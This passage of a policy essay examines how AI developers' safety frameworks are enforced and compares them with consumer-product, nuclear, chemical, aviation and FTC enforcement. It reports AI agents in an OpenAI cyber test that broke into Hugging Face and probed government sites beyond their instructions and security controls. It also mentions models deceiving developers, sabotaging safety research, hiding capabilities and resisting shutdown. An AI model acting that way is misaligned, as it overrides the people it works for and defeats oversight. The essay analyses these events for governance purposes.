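In a close race between secretive companies, the last of these seems the most likely. Anthropic would still have to explain its reasoning in a public Risk Report, which it now publishes every three to six months. If its case relied heavily on the danger rivals already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would have to approve the report. These are useful checks on how the company decides, but they don't require it to stop.

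### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The company had also hoped that its thresholds would help persuade governments and competitors to act, but the test results were too ambiguous and the political climate had turned against regulation. Finally, it said that one company may be unable to build some of the safeguards it would eventually need, citing a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

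One Anthropic executive said it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word. Some also decided that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything, because if Anthropic couldn't make such a commitment, they saw no reason anyone else would.

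The criticism continued, and on 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cite the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. People with such different views probably signed for different reasons, so the number of signatures is better evidence of distrust of the company than of how dangerous its models are.

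Strictly speaking, Anthropic didn't break the promise to pause. It wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while others continued, "has not yet arisen", and it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. It was also honest about the problem. It would have been worse to keep the promise on paper and define the later safeguards so loosely that the company was sure to meet them.

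But the critics are right about the promise's value. Competition among AI companies was already well known in 2023. The promise to pause was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew it because pausing looked likely to do so. Two weeks before the withdrawal, the company had said that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The timing doesn't prove a motive, because crossing the threshold would have required a written case about the risk of models pursuing goals of their own, and Anthropic had already voluntarily published a report on that subject. Still, a lawmaker who had relied on the original promise would have lost it before it was tested.

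Anthropic's own conclusion gives some support to calls for outside rules. The company writes that the best way to carry out its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. Its later revisions have been smaller. In April 2026 it clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

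### Permission to follow a careless rival

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made their safeguards depend partly on what competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework includes a section on "marginal risk", the danger that a model adds to what already exists. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

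OpenAI's conditions are fairly strict, and the duty to announce a change would at least let people object. But the condition about confirming a rival's safeguards may be hard to satisfy, because most companies in the White House study published nothing about how they protect their model weights. A competitor would have to rely on guesswork or leaks. A developer that takes the condition seriously may never be able to use the clause, and one that doesn't could lower its standards because of a mistaken belief about a rival's.

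No developer seems to have announced that it has used such a clause. OpenAI didn't rely on one in its published explanations of how it handled Astra. The clauses are therefore a weakness in the frameworks but not yet a documented failure.

### Work the framework did not cover

The clearest case of a framework failing to cover a dangerous activity is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which happened during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. OpenAI's framework required it to protect a model with High cybersecurity ability against misuse before releasing it, and against misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) before using it widely in-house. A test is not a release, nor is it clearly widespread use. The framework also required strong security controls for such models, but these evidently failed to contain the agents in the test.

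OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. The company acknowledged in August that it had not monitored every training run or test in which a model could use tools. It had concentrated on models its staff used and on its largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest. When OpenAI later re-examined the incident, it concluded that the safeguards on its public products, which were stronger than those on its own agents, would have prevented the attack. It decided that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

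An earlier revision to OpenAI's framework may have contributed to the gap. In April 2025, the company split up the framework's model autonomy category and kept firm thresholds only for AI self-improvement. It moved two other abilities to a list for further research because it thought nobody understood the threats well enough yet. One was a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. The other was the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, which is close to what the agents did about 15 months later. A model with High or Critical abilities still needed a report on its safeguards against misalignment, but no level of autonomy on its own would have stopped a release.

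Anthropic's framework had a gap in cybersecurity too. In April 2026 the company gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations that could use it to secure their software, because the model was so good at hacking. But the capability table in version 3.0 of its policy, which covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, has no threshold for cyberattacks, so releasing the model to everyone apparently wouldn't have crossed one.

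The caution had some basis. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model was much better at finding them. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction gave Anthropic and its partners roughly two months to prepare, but outsiders had no reason to expect the restriction from reading the framework.

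### When companies did stop

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the strongest evidence that a developer will give something up for safety. After the Hugging Face incident, it immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers for any work that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns.

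In September OpenAI halted training of its most advanced models until it was confident that it had better safeguards. Its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that it was the second such pause in three months.

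During the pause, OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes a model more useful to customers, so the company was delaying a commercially attractive feature.

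The pauses came when the company was under financial and competitive pressure. According to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, OpenAI's operating loss had reportedly grown to $12.3 billion in the second quarter, and investors were disappointed that its revenue was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's. Chief executive Sam Altman still expected to release new models soon in August and said that the first pause would mainly affect later ones. That reduced the immediate commercial impact, but a company worried about falling behind would also have reason to avoid delaying later models.

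These steps count as evidence for frameworks only to the extent that the frameworks called for them:

| Step | Did the company's framework require it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic activates ASL-3, May 2025 | Yes, once it could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold |
| Anthropic limits access to Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Apparently not, as it had no cybersecurity threshold |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks, summer 2026 | Not clearly, since the framework had no rule for such an incident |
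| OpenAI restricts work on Astra, August 2026 | Yes if Astra was Critical, and it may have required a full halt |
| OpenAI pauses frontier training, September 2026 | Unclear |
| OpenAI delays GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Only if OpenAI judged that its safeguards left too much risk of severe harm |

The September pause is the hardest to classify because OpenAI's framework doesn't say what should happen if safeguards fail after the company has specified them. The framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while OpenAI is developing a Critical model. If agents get past those safeguards, then arguably the safeguards were never sufficient and development must stop until they are. But the rule to halt applies only until OpenAI has specified its safeguards, which it had done by September.

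So the companies' own judgement seems to have mattered at least as much as their written rules. This reflects well on how OpenAI and Anthropic behaved in those months, but it is weaker evidence of how they, or a less careful developer, would behave under new leadership or closer competition, when written rules would be most useful.

OpenAI has since made more of its practice explicit. On 28 September, during the second pause, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out OpenAI's rules for research, use by its own staff, and release to the public. A model must be reviewed before it moves from one of these stages to the next. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and uses its strongest models to keep testing whether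 the barriers hold. If staff order a halt, a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI wrote these rules only after its agents had broken into another company, but they address the failures of the summer much more directly than the 2025 framework did.

### What outsiders could check

Leaving aside alleged breaches of SB 53, the clearest documented breaches of a framework are small ones by Anthropic, which reported them itself. In a 2024 review of its first year under its framework, Anthropic found that it had finished one set of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, which could make a model look less dangerous than it was. In one area, the tests weren't designed to show the safety margin the framework called for, because Anthropic's methods couldn't predict that margin with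 confidence.

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had made its models meaningfully less safe, which is probably true of a three-day delay. It responded partly by extending the deadline from three months to six, saying the shorter one had led to rushed tests. The public knows about the lapses only because Anthropic chose to disclose them. A less candid company with a worse record would look better, so the absence of known breaches elsewhere is very little evidence that other companies have followed their frameworks.

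Outsiders have the same difficulty with OpenAI's pauses. Liu reports that some people online asked what evidence they would ever see that the company had strengthened its research systems. Others suspected the pauses were marketing, or wondered whether "paused for safety" might become an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. These commenters offered no evidence that OpenAI had done this, but a safety pause and a failed training run do look much the same from outside.

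Anthropic's 2026 policy partly addresses the problem. It requires an outside expert with no financial interest in the company to review a minimally redacted Risk Report and publish the findings, including any concerns about Anthropic's conduct. This applies only when the report covers a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress and the public version leaves out important information. No model had met those conditions when Anthropic adopted the policy, although the company was already trying out such reviews.

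The 35-second limit in OpenAI's new rules is as precise as the three-second limit for a mower blade, and someone with access to the company's systems could check compliance by timing it. For now, OpenAI sets the limit, measures its own performance and decides what to publish. It can also freely drop the limit unless it writes it into the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow.

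## Which kinds of enforcement have worked

An outsider could enforce a rule as precise as OpenAI's 35-second limit, but only if it could detect breaches and penalize them. The CPSC has several ways to do this for consumer products, and researchers have studied other methods in the chemical, nuclear and aviation industries.

### Making companies report their own defects

The CPSC depends heavily on companies to tell it about dangerous products. A company must report immediately if it has information that reasonably suggests a defect could create a substantial risk of injury, whether or not any standard covers the product. This reporting duty gives the agency a much wider reach than its mandatory standards do. From 2007 to 2011, it recorded 397 recalls of products with a mandatory standard and 2,085 of products without one, according to the GAO.

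The duty to report a failure to meet a voluntary standard is far narrower, covering only the two standards on the CPSC's official list. If the agency relied on only part of a standard, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of failures to comply with a voluntary consumer product safety standard* (1992) requires companies to report only failures to meet that part. The CPSC dropped its off-highway vehicle rule partly because it considered the industry's standards effective, but in June 2026 those standards weren't on the list. A manufacturer apparently doesn't have to report a vehicle just because it fails them.

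The weakness of self-reporting is that the company learns about a defect first and has a reason to delay reporting it. For example, between March 2018 and October 2022 the American subsidiary of Johnson Health Tech, a Taiwanese maker of fitness equipment, received at least 874 reports of treadmills unexpectedly speeding up, stopping or changing speed, including 71 reports of injuries. It twice changed how it made the treadmills in 2021, but people kept reporting problems. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) says the subsidiary still didn't notify the agency immediately. In August 2026, almost four years after the recall, it agreed to pay $16.875 million, according to the CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026).

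This was the group's third penalty for late reporting. It had already paid $500,000 over an earlier treadmill (CPSC, *Johnson Health Tech Co. and Horizon Fitness Inc. to Pay $500,000 Penalty*) and $3 million over elliptical trainers (CPSC, *Johnson Health Tech Agrees to Pay $3 Million Civil Penalty*, 2015). Evidently, neither payment was enough to stop it from reporting late again. The latest penalty is close to the legal maximum of about $17 million for one series of related violations. Peloton, another treadmill company, paid more than that, $19.065 million, only because it had committed two distinct violations, the CPSC explained.

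A cap like this can make it profitable to delay a recall. A company that thinks it has a one in four chance of being caught would expect a $17 million penalty to cost it $4.25 million on average, and a large company could easily save more than that by delaying. California's SB 53 caps the penalty for one violation at $1 million.

The CPSC seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. Feldman (2026), in *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on $16.875 Million Civil Penalty*, writes that the agency now seeks compliance monitoring where "monetary penalties alone are insufficient". Johnson must appoint a product safety official, audit itself every year and send the CPSC sworn reports for three years. The agency also reported the first criminal sentences in its history in January 2026, against executives of a Chinese electronics firm's American subsidiary. An executive can't treat a prison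 sentence as a business expense, the way a company can treat a fine. But one case can't show whether prison sentences deter others.

### Recalls and seizures

Recalls work well for unsold products but badly for those already in people's homes. The CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) found that companies had refunded, replaced or repaired 65% of all recalled units across 865 closed cases. But Kids In Danger's *New KID Reports Show Urgent Improvements Needed* (2024) found that companies had successfully recalled only 22% of the children's products already with consumers.

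Both figures can be true of the same recall. Suppose a company recalls 1,000 heaters, 550 of which are still in warehouses and shops. It can destroy those at once. If 100 of the 450 people who own a heater respond, the correction rate is 65%, but 350 of the 450 heaters in people's homes (78%) are still there.

A recall needs a way to reach owners and someone to check whether they respond. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) requires companies to file monthly progress reports. For recalls closed between February 2016 and May 2020, however, the Government Accountability Office found that only 61% of firms had filed more than three-quarters of their reports. The CPSC did not centrally track whether firms had filed them.

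Stopping a product at the border avoids having to find its owners later. Under a 2008 law, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission can declare a product feature a substantial hazard, and customs officers must then refuse entry to products with that feature. The commission has done this for drawstrings on children's coats and for hand-held hair dryers that don't protect against electric shock if they fall into water. In two months in late 2011, officials at ports found about 240 products that broke at least one requirement, including some of these dryers.

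The law requires the hazard to be "readily observable", because an inspector has to recognise it at the port. This rules out hazards such as lead in paint, which only a laboratory can find. An AI model is even harder to inspect, and a developer can release one without anything crossing a border. The nearest equivalent would be a requirement that an outsider can check quickly, such as publishing a risk assessment before release.

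### Outside tests and who pays for them

The same 2008 law requires manufacturers and importers of children's products to have them tested by laboratories that the CPSC accepts. This makes it harder for a company to certify its own work, but the company still chooses and pays the laboratory. In 2025 the CPSC withdrew its acceptance of four Chinese laboratories that had issued unreliable or falsified reports. Outside testers can fail, and the agency was able to detect and remove at least some that did, though these cases don't show how many others it missed.

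The evidence on why outside testers fail is better. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required polluting plants to hire private auditors. Under the usual system, each plant picked and paid its own auditor, and auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it.

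For about half the plants, the researchers changed the auditor's incentives:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. The researchers assigned plants to the two systems at random, so this is much stronger evidence than most of the evidence on enforcement. The changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered, but it does support having the state assign evaluators, as California's AB 1 would, rather than letting developers hire them. AI evaluations are harder to check than pollution measurements, which the engineers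 in Gujarat could repeat with standard equipment. A second evaluator who tests an AI model may get a different answer even if the first one was honest.

### Turning infant standards into law

Congress also used the 2008 law to make voluntary standards for infant products mandatory, and the threat of stricter federal rules made standards committees listen to the CPSC. Mandatory standards made enforcement simpler because selling a product that fails one is illegal in itself. To act against a product covered only by a voluntary standard, the agency generally has to show that the product is defective and creates a substantial risk.

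This helps only if the CPSC can reach the seller. The CPSC (2026) warned parents to stop using Pvauert infant walkers immediately because they violated the mandatory standard and could cause fatal falls, but a warning reaches only the parents who hear about it. The agency says that in 2025 it also sent online marketplaces more than 88,250 notices to take down recalled or illegal products, roughly 50% more than the year before. In November 2026 a federal court in Maryland ruled for the agency in what the CPSC (2026) called a "landmark" e-commerce case.

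Because there are so few frontier developers, a mandatory standard for AI would be easier to enforce in this respect, unless a company had published its model's weights.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme that its trade association required all members to join. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing for emergencies. In the early years they reported their own progress to the association, which neither required outside inspections nor expelled firms that fell short.

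King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using federal data on toxic releases from about 3,600 facilities owned by roughly 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each facility's releases with the amount expected for its size and industry. Members polluted more than comparable firms before they joined, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members.

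The slower progress doesn't prove that the programme did harm, because the dirtier firms might have found it harder to improve. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for differences between the firms that joined and those that didn't. Using data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised toxic air pollution by about 16% on average. This may be because members used the programme's good name to relieve pressure from the public and regulators. Neither study found evidence that promises without sanctions reduced pollution.

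Frontier developers' voluntary frameworks have several of the same features. Companies adopted them partly in response to public concern and mostly report on their own progress, and no industry body expels a company that does badly.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators built a much stronger system after the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Later that year they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that sets standards for running nuclear plants and inspects them. Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes how it works, based on interviews and documents:

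- A team that includes staff from other utilities visits each plant about every two years and spends roughly two weeks there.
- INPO gives the plant a grade and tells the utility what it has to fix.
- The heads of all the utilities meet each year and learn how one another's plants did.
- INPO's findings also affect what a plant pays for insurance.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can shut the plant down.

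The book's title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could destroy the whole industry, so each company had a strong reason to care how the others behaved.

That pressure wasn't always enough by itself. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did little. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the company's board, and its top executives soon left. The company made serious changes only after the regulator had stopped it from earning money.

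Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. Rees gives INPO much of the credit, but every American operator belonged to it, so there were no non-members to compare. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The decline is good evidence that the system as a whole worked, but INPO's contribution is hard to separate from the rest.

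INPO also keeps its inspection reports confidential. Rees thought this encouraged operators to be candid, but it means the public has to trust INPO and the NRC. A similar institute for frontier AI could find problems that companies would never publish. It would need a regulator with access to its findings, because outsiders couldn't otherwise tell a strict institute from a lenient one.

### When firms act on a promise to police themselves

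*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined more directly whether regulators affect how well companies keep such promises. The US Environmental Protection Agency offers lower penalties to companies that look for, report and correct their own violations. The study treated using this scheme as a commitment to self-regulation. It compared industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act that made the commitment with others that didn't, from 1993 to 2003.

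Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. Facilities with poor compliance records, which regulators would most like to reform, were less likely to follow through, as were those that had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions.

Chain saw makers accepted a stronger standard only after the CPSC began work on a rule. This does not contradict the result about threats, because a threat is more likely to make an industry agree to a written standard that outsiders can check than to make a reluctant manager search honestly for problems that nobody else would find. Safety frameworks depend heavily on this kind of search, so a regulator who uses threats to get better frameworks would also need frequent inspections to see whether companies follow them.

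The study's main limitation is that companies chose whether to join the scheme, and those that did may have differed from those that didn't in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The planes' flight-control software, called MCAS, relied on a single sensor at a time. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots couldn't regain control.

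The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the Boeing 737 MAX, but Boeing employees did much of the work on its behalf. The FAA has used this system for decades because it doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. According to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA at first let Boeing handle 28 of the 87 certification plans, but by November 2016 it had handed over 79 of 91.

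During development, Boeing raised the amount its MCAS software could move the tail surface at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The inspector general found that key FAA engineers did not know about the change. The FAA, which did not fully understand what the software did, also agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. The FAA had just over 40 staff to oversee about 1,500 Boeing employees doing certification work.

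Those employees were also under pressure from their own company. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey reported by the House transportation committee (2020), 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted to avoid changes that would require pilots to train in a simulator.

American aviation became extremely safe under the same system of delegation, so delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes. The FAA's mistake was to delegate so much that it could no longer recognise when the company made an important change. In December 2020 Congress gave the agency more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose critical safety information.

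An AI regulator would probably have to rely on developers' own staff too, since they know the models best. The 737 MAX case suggests that the regulator should at least choose for itself which questions to examine, and require developers to report any changes to a model after the first assessment.

### Punishing broken promises

A government can also punish companies that mislead people about their safety measures, even if it hasn't written any safety standards. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

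Courts have upheld the FTC's power to act on broken promises. Orkin, a pest control company, had sold customers a lifetime guarantee that they could renew for a fixed annual fee. In 1980 it raised the fee for about 207,000 of them. The FTC ordered Orkin to reverse the increase, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1988. The court treated the increase as unfair rather than deceptive, but the case shows that a company can't always abandon a promise because keeping it has become expensive.

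A framework is harder to enforce this way. Orkin's customers had contracts, but an AI developer usually reserves the right to revise its framework. If the developer announces a change before acting on it, the FTC would struggle to show that anyone was misled.

The case against the hotel company Wyndham is a closer comparison. Wyndham said on its website that it protected guests' data with "industry standard practices". Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and obtained details of more than 619,000 payment cards. The FTC sued, alleging both deception and unfairness. A district court let both claims go ahead, and in 2015 an appeals court confirmed that the FTC could use its unfairness power against poor data security. Wyndham settled before any court decided whether it had broken its promise. It paid no fine but agreed to annual outside audits of its card security for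 up to 20 years.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to an order about its privacy promises in 2012, and the FTC later accused it of violating that order. In 2020 a federal judge approved a $5 billion penalty. This process can be powerful against repeat offenders but is a poor defence against a catastrophe that happens only once. The order must also be precise. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to have reasonable data security, because the order was too vague to enforce.

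### What the successes have in common

Nuclear operators did better than members of Responsible Care partly because outsiders inspected their plants, a regulator could shut the plants down, and other operators and insurers penalized poor performance. However, two other cases show that these three conditions do not guarantee success and are not always necessary.

| Case | Outside inspection | Threat from government | Pressure from peers or insurers | Result |
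|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators after 1979 | Frequent | Strong | Strong | Far fewer emergency shutdowns |
| Responsible Care, pollution | None required by the programme | Not tied to the programme | Weak | No improvement over non-members |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Too little of MCAS | Weak in practice | Weak | Two crashes |
| Davis-Besse nuclear plant | Frequent | Strong | Strong | A serious near miss |
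| Responsible Care, accidents | None required by the programme | Not tied to the programme | Weak | About 69% fewer accidents |

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. The acid had gone through more than six inches of steel, and only a thin inner lining still held back the pressurised water. Inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had both missed the damage. The operator had given the NRC false information about its own inspections, and the NRC had let it postpone a shutdown for more checks. In 2006 the operator paid $28 million to settle a criminal case. Even frequent inspections can fail if inspectors rely on the company's account of the most important part.

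In a separate study of the same 2,963 plants, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership in Responsible Care reduced accidents by about 69%, though they found that it increased pollution. The most likely reason is that an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. When safety also saves the company money, advice and shared methods may be enough.

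AI developers have good reasons of their own to stop thieves from stealing their models or agents from damaging their research systems, so voluntary cooperation may work fairly well for those risks. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a pandemic or an attack on someone else's infrastructure, so outside inspection and penalties matter most there.

Frontier AI currently lacks much of what made the nuclear system work. Developers don't inspect one another, and insurers put little pressure on them. But developers may well depend on each other's safety, as nuclear operators do, because a disaster caused by one company's model could lead governments to restrict them all.

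### Whether the enforcer has enough people and power

All these tools depend on an agency with enough staff to use them. The CPSC had about 400 full-time staff in 2007, less than half as many as in 1980, according to Claims Journal (2007). Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls, and Recent Enforcement Actions* reports that staffing later rose to about 545 in the 2024 financial year, but that the agency's 2026 budget request provided for only 459, a cut of 16%. The agency oversees more than 15,000 types of product, so this would leave about one employee for every 33 types.

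The Consumer Product Safety Commission lost most of its leaders in 2025. In May, President Trump removed the three Democratic commissioners, which Consumer Reports called "an appalling and lawless attack" on the agency's independence. A Republican commissioner resigned in August, leaving Peter Feldman as the only member of a commission that normally has five and needs three for a quorum.

The commissioners had delegated many of their powers beforehand, so staff could keep negotiating recalls and penalties. Morrison Foerster's *It Takes Three to Quorum* (2026) notes that the commission generally can't delegate its power to issue subpoenas, which compel witnesses to testify and companies to hand over evidence. This gap is significant because the agency relies mainly on companies' own reports for information. Sidley's *Product Liability Update* (2026) adds that the CPSC could not hold formal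 votes or advance significant rules.

The effect on rules is partly disputed. Richard Trumka, one of the removed commissioners, told CBS News that more than a dozen proposed rules had stalled, including one to make button batteries in toys harder for children to reach. Swallowing one can cause fatal burns. In CBS News' *A mom pushed for a toy regulation after her baby died*, the CPSC denied that it was hindered and said its work on rules and enforcement was continuing. The toy industry's trade association argued that the existing standard had no proven flaws. The missing quorum may not be the only reason the rule stalled, since the agency's leaders also wanted fewer rules.

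The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) describes this period as one of its most successful. It reported a record 542 recalls and warnings in 2025, 32% more than the year before. Brien Lorenze, then its executive director, told senators in June 2026 that monthly recalls had risen by 73% since he joined in March 2025, and takedowns from online marketplaces by 208%, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). In its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), the CPSC Office of Inspector General praised the new leadership for holding staff to account, but also listed resource management among the agency's most serious challenges. The office had not yet audited the new data systems meant to find dangerous products faster.

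Consumer Reports gives a very different account. Its *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026), published that autumn, reported that unsafe products were flooding the market and that former staff feared the CPSC was weaker than ever. Its earlier statement, *CPSC Budget Request Would Eliminate Agency, Jeopardize Public Safety*, opposed a plan to close the CPSC and move its work to the health department. The Consumer Federation of America's *139 Stakeholders Urge Congress to Protect the Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026) shows that the administration again proposed a restructuring in its 2027 budget.

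Both accounts could be partly right. An agency with fewer people can issue more recalls and warnings by concentrating on quick cases, but it may then neglect research and rules that would prevent injuries years later. More recalls could also mean that more dangerous products are reaching the market. The agency's figures measure its activity rather than how many people it protected. Former staff, for their part, may be inclined to think badly of the leaders who replaced them. Injury figures would be better evidence, but they will take time to show any effect.

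The Senate confirmed Lorenze and Karen Sessions by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026. The quorum returned when Lorenze took office on 8 September, according to the CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). The commission can now vote on rules and issue subpoenas again, but it could easily lose those powers. Feldman's term was due to expire in October, though he was still acting chairman when he gave a speech on criminal enforcement on the 28th. If he leaves and nobody replaces him, the other two can act as a quorum for only six months.

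The president can also remove commissioners more easily since June 2026, when the Supreme Court overruled the precedent that had let Congress protect members of such agencies from dismissal. Feldman (2026), in *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman Regarding the Supreme Court's Decision*, welcomed the ruling as making officials accountable to the president. A new federal AI regulator would face the same risk, so a law that relied on it alone could lose much of its force after one election.

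## How the enforcement of AI safety frameworks stands

No US federal agency is specifically responsible for enforcing AI safety frameworks, so enforcement has been left to the states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. By December, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced no penalty under SB 53, though he had sued one frontier developer over its safety practices under older laws.

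### The first alleged breach

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Within a week, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release violated the framework and therefore California's new AI safety law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

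The allegation concerned safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model with High cybersecurity ability, and said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced other protections with the release, including safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced functions. Those protections seem to deal mostly with people misusing the model.

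OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It argued that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on its tests and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report published with the model.

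Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote on X that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on what it considered reasonable proxies.

A court would have had to interpret the framework before it could decide whether OpenAI had broken it. SB 53's good-faith exemption wouldn't have settled the matter, because it protects a developer's statements, not a failure to comply. The question is harder if the safety report changed the rule rather than explained it, because OpenAI then made the change at the same time as the release the rule was supposed to govern. SB 53 allows 30 days to publish and justify a change, but the law is unclear on whether a change can excuse a release made on the same day.

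Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public case followed, so the allegation remains unresolved. An agency with the power to review frameworks in advance, as Braithwaite proposed, could have asked OpenAI to clarify the ambiguous sentence before relying on it for any model.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

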